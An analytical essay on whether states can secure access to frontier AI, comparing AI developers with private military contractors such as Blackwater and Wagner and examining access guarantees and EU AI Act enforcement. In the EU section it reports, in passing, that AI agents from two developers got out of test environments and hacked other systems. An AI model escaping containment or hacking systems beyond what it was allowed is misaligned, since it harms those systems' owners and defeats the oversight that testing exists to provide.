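Woodward and Rogoyski think no state outside the United States and China is on a credible path to training frontier models independently. They cite estimates that the cost of a frontier training run has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016, and 3.5 a year since 2020, and could pass $1 billion by 2027. At those rates, if a frontier run costs $1 billion today, one two years later would cost $5.8–12 billion.

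Matching an existing model gets cheaper over time. Better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost about $125 million in two years, even if chips got no cheaper. A determined state can therefore always build a model as good as those of a couple of years ago. Such a model is useful for working in a national language or with a sensitive archive, but a state could usually get the same benefit by adapting an open-weight model for less than $10 million.

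Spending on AI has not made countries independent so far. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024 and produced its own open-weight models, called Falcon. But it still uses American chips and accepted limits on its cooperation with China to get them. Britain has committed £2 billion to expand its public AI computing twentyfold by 2030, and a group of British companies is training a national open-weight model on Isambard-AI. That machine draws about 5 megawatts, while a frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. About 70% of national AI projects have a foreign partner, according to an index that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, and four-fifths of those partners are American.

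Countries can afford more if they pool their money. The European Union plans four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. Even five together would have fewer chips than SpaceX's Colossus 2, which has about 550,000. European industry also pays roughly twice the American price for electricity, and the chips would come from abroad. Such sites could still train a respectable model and run it for many governments. The members would have to agree in advance on who gets the machines in a crisis, when they would all want more.

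### The layered strategy

Since no single substitute is good enough, Woodward and Rogoyski propose combining several. A state would negotiate guarantees of access to frontier models, run weaker models at home, keep open weights in reserve, share larger machines with its neighbours, train skilled staff and maintain ordinary cybersecurity. They roughly estimate that the measures a state can take alone would cost much less than frontier training.

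| Measure | Rough cost | Risk it reduces | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home machines running open-weight or licensed models | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Losing a foreign service | The models lag behind the frontier |
| Legal control over data and audits | Modest | Foreign access to sensitive data | Supplies no model |
| Adapted national-language models | Under $10 million each | Neglect of local needs | Someone else must publish good weights |
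| Testing and skilled staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Being unable to judge or run models | Developers can pay staff more |

The strategy improves a state's bargaining position even if the state never uses the reserve model, because a cut-off would do less harm. How much less depends on preparation, so Woodward and Rogoyski want operators of critical systems to regularly practise switching to the reserve model. A power company that has never practised may discover during a cut-off that its software works only with the model it has lost.

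The strategy helps least in cyber defence, where an attacker may have a better model than the defender's reserve. The paper itself calls a trailing capability "a floor, not parity". According to the paper, a country with little money would also gain more protection today by fixing basic weaknesses, such as unpatched software and stolen passwords, than by training a model. This advice is sensible, and it makes the case for expensive national models weaker than many governments assume.

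Some critics doubt that any of this is necessary, because controls on software tend to fail. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption in the 1990s but had largely dropped the restrictions by 2000 because the knowledge had spread anyway. Woodward and Rogoyski reply that a failing control can still do harm for months or years before it collapses. Their reply is convincing for cyber defence, where months matter, but less so for a tax office that could wait for an open-weight equivalent.

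### Guarantees of access

A contract can protect a customer from a developer's commercial decisions by requiring notice, a transition period and compensation if the developer withdraws a model. But a developer cannot promise to disobey its own government, and a court in its home country would be very unlikely to order it to. As a result, most customers who lost access to Fable in June had no contractual remedy.

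Only the producer state can promise not to issue such an order. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest agreements like those for energy and defence supplies, with published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies when a state breaks the agreement. Such an agreement would have helped in June, when a few days' consultation might have produced an exemption for allied governments.

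Making the promise last is difficult. In January 2025 the Biden administration's export framework gave eighteen close allies preferential treatment, but the Trump administration abandoned the framework four months later, before its main obligations took effect. A treaty would be harder to drop than a regulation, but a government that believes a model is dangerous will probably restrict the model first and argue about the treaty afterwards. Guarantees can also come with conditions, such as the limits on working with China that the Emirates accepted.

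Dependent states have a few things to offer or withhold in return. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the leading maker of the machines that print advanced chips, and Taiwan makes most of those chips. A guarantee backed by this mutual dependence would be more credible than one backed by goodwill. But carrying out a threat to withhold supplies would be dangerous, because a halt in chip production would hurt the countries that imposed it as well as the United States.

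A better guarantee might include an encrypted copy of the weights, stored in the allied country, that the ally could run if the service stopped. The producer state would have to approve the export beforehand, giving up some of its power. The copy would become outdated, but it would give the ally time to negotiate.

### What the European Union can do

The European Union has no leading AI developer, but it has a large market and a law to regulate it. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026).

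The first targets may be Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Reuters (2026), Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to formally investigate both as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission had reportedly already asked them how they contain and test their models. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026), some lawyers argue that the law doesn't cover such tests because it exempts research. That argument seems weaker for a model that Europeans can already buy than for an experimental one, because an incident during testing may reveal a danger in the product.

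If Anthropic's annual turnover were $14 billion, the rate it reported in February, the maximum fine would be $420 million. That would hurt, since it is more than four times what the company's Pentagon agreement could have brought in over a year, but a company growing as fast as Anthropic could pay it.

Losing the European market would probably cost a developer more than a fine. The maximum fine is 3% of a year's worldwide revenue, so a year's exclusion would cost more than that if Europe supplies over 3% of the developer's sales, and five times as much if Europe supplies 15%. The loss would hurt Anthropic because it owes its cloud suppliers minimum payments whether or not it uses their machines. But it was short of computing power earlier this year, and a developer with such a shortage can use the capacity that served Europeans for customers elsewhere.

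Exclusion would also hurt Europe, whose companies and governments would lose models that their competitors kept. The Commission's threat is therefore most credible when its demand is easy to meet. A developer would probably agree to strengthen the barriers around its tests, or to let European officials examine a model, to keep its European customers. It would be much less likely to accept a demand that conflicted with American law or a Pentagon contract. The AI Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it gives Europe little say over how armies use these models.

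The Commission's market powers allow it to keep a model out of Europe, but not to force a developer to supply one. Even if these powers had been in force in June, the Commission could not have used them to bring Fable back.

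## How states have kept and lost control of private military contractors

Europe is one of many markets for an AI developer, which limits what the European Commission can demand. A private military contractor may earn most of its income from a single government and also need a government's permission to operate. If governments could control suppliers just by paying and licensing them, these firms would be among the easiest to control.

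### What a hired firm knows and wants

Economists call the general difficulty the principal-agent problem. A principal hires an agent that usually knows more about the work and has its own aims, such as profit. The principal can choose the agent carefully, watch it and punish bad work, but all of this costs money and works poorly if the principal can't tell what the agent did.

Peter Singer, a political scientist, applied this idea to military firms in *Corporate Warriors* (2001). He argued that war makes the problem worse, because few clients have experience hiring fighters and it is hard to monitor fighters in battle. Ethiopia leased a small air force, with pilots and ground staff, from the Russian company Sukhoi for its war with Eritrea in the late 1990s. Some observers suspected that the pilots held back, since they rarely fought Eritrea's aircraft. A firm that avoids risk keeps its planes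 and may prolong its contract, and the client may never be able to prove that the firm held back.

Singer described two ways a client can lose control of a contractor altogether, and Sierra Leone may have experienced both. Gurkha Security Guards, a British-run firm, broke its contract and left after rebels killed its commander. Another company, Executive Outcomes, was later suspected of helping to replace the leader who had hired it with a general it preferred.

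The industry's defenders replied that a firm will struggle to find new clients if it deserts one. Singer thought short-term fears could outweigh that concern, because a firm may never work for the same client again. His argument applies less to AI developers, which hope to sell to the same governments for years. But refusing a government can also help a developer's reputation, as it did for Anthropic when users downloaded Claude in protest at OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon.

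Deborah Avant, another political scientist, distinguishes three kinds of control over force in *The Market for Force* (2005). Functional control is about how well a force does its job, political control is about who decides how to use it, and social control is about whether its use fits the society's values. A government can gain one kind and lose another. For example, hiring a contractor might keep diplomats safe but let officials avoid a debate in the legislature about sending more troops. In a later essay, Avant and a co-author called the American record with contractors "a mixed bag".

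### Afghan aircraft without their mechanics

The Afghan air force flew its own aircraft, but American-funded contractors did most of the maintenance. *Afghan Air Forces* (2022), an audit by the US inspector general for Afghan reconstruction (SIGAR), reports that in March 2020 Afghans did 95% of the maintenance on the Mi-17, a Soviet-designed helicopter they knew well. They did 40% on two types of light aircraft and 30% or less on the other four types. Contractors did all the work on the American Black Hawk helicopters. The air force had 152 people in posts for Black Hawk mechanics, but its American advisers later reported that it had no such mechanics.

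The Pentagon had made this dependence worse by replacing Mi-17s with Black Hawks, partly because Russia had annexed Crimea and Russian-made parts were hard to get. In 2017 the advisers had expected the Afghans to be able to do all the maintenance on the Mi-17s by 2019. The switch delayed the air force's self-sufficiency until at least 2030, according to SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023).

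In February 2020 the United States agreed with the Taliban to withdraw its contractors as well as its troops within 14 months. In January 2021 the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) warned the Pentagon that the Afghan air force might lose essential support, and recommended that commanders finish a plan for replacing it. The commanders agreed, but in May the United States withdrew the on-site contract mechanics without an adequate replacement. After June the contractors could advise their Afghan counterparts only remotely.

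As a result, the share of Black Hawks ready to fly fell from 77% in April and May to 39% in June, according to SIGAR figures in Military.com's *After US Withdrawal, Can Afghan Air Force Keep Planes Flying?* (2021). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Watchdog* reported that readiness fell for five of the seven aircraft types that month. Isolated bases relied on these aircraft for supplies. Some soldiers ran out of ammunition, and some died because nobody could fly them out.

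The departure of the mechanics explains only part of this. Afghan crews were also flying their aircraft much harder than usual as the Taliban attacked. SIGAR also attributed the army's collapse in August to the loss of American airstrikes, poor morale and President Ghani's constant changes of commanders. Better maintenance would have helped the army keep fighting, but it probably wouldn't have saved the government.

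The contractors left because the US government, which paid them, had agreed with the Taliban to withdraw them. The Afghans used a service that another government had bought, much like Ukraine with Starshield. When the Pentagon remarked that the American military also relies on contractors to maintain its aircraft, SIGAR called the comparison faulty because the Americans relied on contractors from their own country, while the Afghans relied on foreign ones.

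Owning equipment therefore gives a state independence only while the state can maintain it. A government with custody of a model is better off than the Afghans were in one respect, because weights don't wear out. But chips fail, and the software that runs the model needs repairs and security updates. If foreign contractors do that work, the government could lose the use of a model it still holds.

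### Nisour Square and the long route to convictions

Blackwater, an American security company, guarded US diplomats in Iraq under a State Department contract. In August 2007 a department investigator named Richter warned that weak oversight was making the government "subservient" to the company, according to *Blackwater and Subservient State Department* by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group in Washington.

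On 16 September a car bomb exploded near a diplomat under Blackwater's protection. A support team of 19 guards drove out to help. Its shift leader ignored an order from Blackwater's command and took the team to block Nisour Square, a busy Baghdad traffic circle. Seven of the guards opened fire. They killed 14 unarmed civilians and injured at least 17 more, some of whom were trying to escape.

American prosecutors had to show they could charge the Blackwater guards at all. A 2004 order by the American-led occupation authority kept foreign contractors out of Iraqi courts, as Democracy Now!'s *State Dept. Renews Blackwater Contract* noted. A 2000 law let American prosecutors charge the Pentagon's contractors for crimes committed abroad, and in 2004 Congress extended it to contractors of other agencies whose work supported the Pentagon's mission. The guards argued that the law didn't cover them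 because they worked for diplomats. The D.C. Circuit disagreed in *United States v. Slatten* (2017), partly because Blackwater's work had freed soldiers for other tasks.

The State Department had also made the prosecution harder by requiring the guards to give statements right after the shooting. A judge dismissed the case in 2009 because those compelled statements had tainted it. The D.C. Circuit revived the case in 2011, and a jury convicted four guards in October 2014. Three were sentenced to 30 years and a day, and the fourth, Nicholas Slatten, to life for murder. In 2017 the D.C. Circuit set aside Slatten's conviction because the jury should have heard another guard's statements that he, not Slatten, had fired first. It also ruled the other three guards' sentences unconstitutional.

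Slatten's second trial ended without a verdict. A third jury convicted him, and in August 2019 he again received a life sentence, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Blackwater Employee Sentenced to Life Imprisonment for Murder in 2007 Shooting*. In September 2019 the other three received new terms ranging from about twelve and a half to fifteen years. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Blackwater Employee RE-Sentenced for Fatal 2007 Shooting at Nisur Square* (2019) quotes the judge as saying, "We hold our Armed Forces and our contractors accountable for their actions". On 22 December 2020 President Trump pardoned all four.

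The State Department extended Blackwater's Iraq contract for a year in April 2008, while the FBI was still investigating the company's guards. Patrick Kennedy, the department's under secretary for management, said that if the contractors went, "we would have to leave Iraq". The department gave up Blackwater only when the Iraqi government forced the change by refusing the company an operating licence. JURIST's *State Department not renewing Blackwater Iraq contract* (2009) reported that the department would let the contract expire that May.

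The Blackwater trials established what happened in Baghdad in 2007 and punished four men, at least for a time. The State Department did not command the convoy involved, and the first verdicts came seven years later, too late to affect how it supervised the company there. Prosecutors investigating harm from a military AI system could face similar trouble with evidence and jurisdiction if the developer, the integrator and the agency each held part of the record.

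### Wagner's mutiny and the ministry's takeover

Russia paid the Wagner Group, its best-known private military company, without ever licensing it. Russian law bans such companies, but the authorities tolerated Wagner because it was useful in Africa, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Africa Corps Maintains Russia's Presence in Africa After Wagner's Departure from Mali*. Wagner's owner, Yevgeny Prigozhin, also supplied the army with food.

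President Putin said on 27 June 2023 that the state had "fully funded" Wagner, paying 86 billion roubles for wages and bonuses in the year to May 2023 and another 110 billion for insurance (Interfax's *Wagner Group fully funded from Russian budget*). The two payments total about $2.2 billion at the exchange rate Janes used.

Russia's funding of Wagner did not keep the group loyal. Its leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, had quarrelled for months with the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, who wanted Wagner's fighters to sign contracts with the ministry. On the evening of 23 June 2023, Prigozhin accused the ministry of firing missiles at his camps, The Insider reported. His men took over a military headquarters in the southern city of Rostov-on-Don and drove towards Moscow. They turned back the next day under a deal that dropped the criminal charges against him and sent him to Belarus. He died in a plane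 crash two months later.

Putin could have stopped Wagner's wages, but that would have done little against an armed column already on the road. Over a longer period, money and official support mattered much more. ACLED, a research group that records armed conflicts, judged in *What does the Wagner Group's exit from Mali mean for Russian activity* (2025) that the company's structure was not sustainable without Prigozhin and the Kremlin's patronage.

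Russia's defence ministry took over Wagner's operations in Syria in late 2023, Libya in early 2024 and Mali in June 2025, according to a British intelligence update quoted by Kyiv Post (2025). In Africa it did this mainly through a new force, Africa Corps. Many of Wagner's men stayed on, and *Putin's New Frontier*, a study of the force, calls the change largely a rebranding.

The takeover was incomplete. In July 2025 Britain estimated that Wagner still had about 2,000 people working independently in the Central African Republic and 300 in Belarus. Researchers from RAND, an American think tank, wrote in The Moscow Times (2025) that Moscow had replaced some of Wagner's leaders in the Central African Republic to gain more control, so Wagner may be less independent there than Britain's estimate implies.

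Russia also lost the ability to plausibly deny involvement in what these fighters did, as the RAND researchers pointed out. Battles involving Russian fighters in Mali fell 25%, from 537 in 2024 to 402 in 2025, according to ACLED figures in ADF Magazine (2026), which the US military's Africa Command publishes. In Avant's terms, Moscow gained political control but may have made the force less effective. However, it may have wanted its men to fight less, in which case the drop is a sign of control.

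The Russian state had paid for the Wagner fighters' services without gaining command of them. It recovered most of its control because its army was much larger than Wagner's force and it could offer the fighters other jobs.

### When a state is legally responsible

A state may rely on a private group, and even pay for everything it does, without being legally responsible for how it behaves. The leading case is the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*. The United States had funded, trained and armed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, but the court held that this was not enough to make it responsible for their abuses. Nicaragua would have had to show that the United States had "effective control" of the particular operations in which the abuses took place. The court did hold the United States responsible for its own conduct, including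 supporting the contras and mining Nicaraguan waters.

The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the general rule in 2001. Under Article 8 of its articles on state responsibility, a private group's conduct counts as the state's if the group carries it out on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. In 1999, a tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had proposed a looser test of "overall control" for organised armed groups, but the International Court of Justice rejected it for state responsibility in 2007.

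A state is also responsible for contractors' actions if it makes them part of its armed forces or its law empowers them to exercise governmental authority. This holds even when they disobey orders, as long as they are acting in that role. At Nisour Square, the shift leader had ignored an order, so it would be hard to argue that the United States directed the shooting. A lawyer could argue instead that armed protection of diplomats is a governmental function. The American trials concerned the guards' personal guilt and did not settle this question.

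Dependence and legal responsibility rest on different facts. Kennedy's remark concerned what the United States would lose without its contractors, whereas the legal test is whether the state directed a particular act. A weakness of this test is that it can reward a government for keeping its distance, since closer supervision may make it responsible for more. But governments still have duties regarding contractors they don't direct. Five UN experts condemned Trump's pardons, saying the Geneva Conventions require states to hold war criminals accountable even when they are private contractors (UN Geneva's *US pardons Blackwater guards* (2020)).

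The effective control test matters less when an army uses an AI model itself. Soldiers are part of the state, so the state is responsible for their unlawful attacks whether or not it controls the company that trained the model they used. The test would matter more if a government hired a company to run the whole operation.

### The Montreux Document

A year after Nisour Square, 17 states, including the United States, Iraq, Afghanistan and China, endorsed the Montreux Document, which Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross had developed. Dozens more states have joined since, but Russia has not.

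The document sets out existing legal duties and recommends good practices for states that hire military and security companies, states where the companies work and states where they are based. Its topics include licences, background checks, training, rules on using force and ways to investigate crimes. It also confirms that hiring a company does not by itself make a state responsible for everything the company does.

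The Montreux Document's main strength is that it makes clear which duties belong to each state, so states have less excuse to leave them to one another. That would have been useful in Iraq, where local courts had no power over Blackwater's guards and American prosecutors had to argue over whether they had jurisdiction. The document also helped lead to a 2010 code of conduct for companies, which some governments later made a condition of their contracts.

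The Montreux Document is not binding, and it created no body to punish a state that ignores it. It couldn't have prevented the pardons of Blackwater guards, and it doesn't apply to Russia, Wagner's main sponsor. It also does little to reduce governments' dependence on contractors. A government could follow every recommendation on choosing and monitoring a contractor and still have nobody to replace it with, which was the State Department's difficulty with Blackwater in 2008.

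### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Of the two dangers Singer describes, the more relevant one for AI is that the supplier leaves. An AI developer has no armed force, so it cannot march on a capital as Wagner did.

A government can respond to that danger more easily with AI in one way, because it can copy a model if it holds the weights. It can hire or disarm a contractor's soldiers but cannot duplicate them.

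Replacing the developer's future work is harder. The Russian ministry took over people, bases and weapons that already existed. A government that seized a developer's offices could take its current weights, its code and any partly trained model, but it would need the researchers to build a successor, and they could resign, as they could under a Defense Production Act order.

For a government, hiring AI researchers directly would be the closest equivalent to Russia's offer of new contracts to Wagner's men. Many of those men had few other employers who would pay for their skills, while leading AI researchers can choose among several rich companies.
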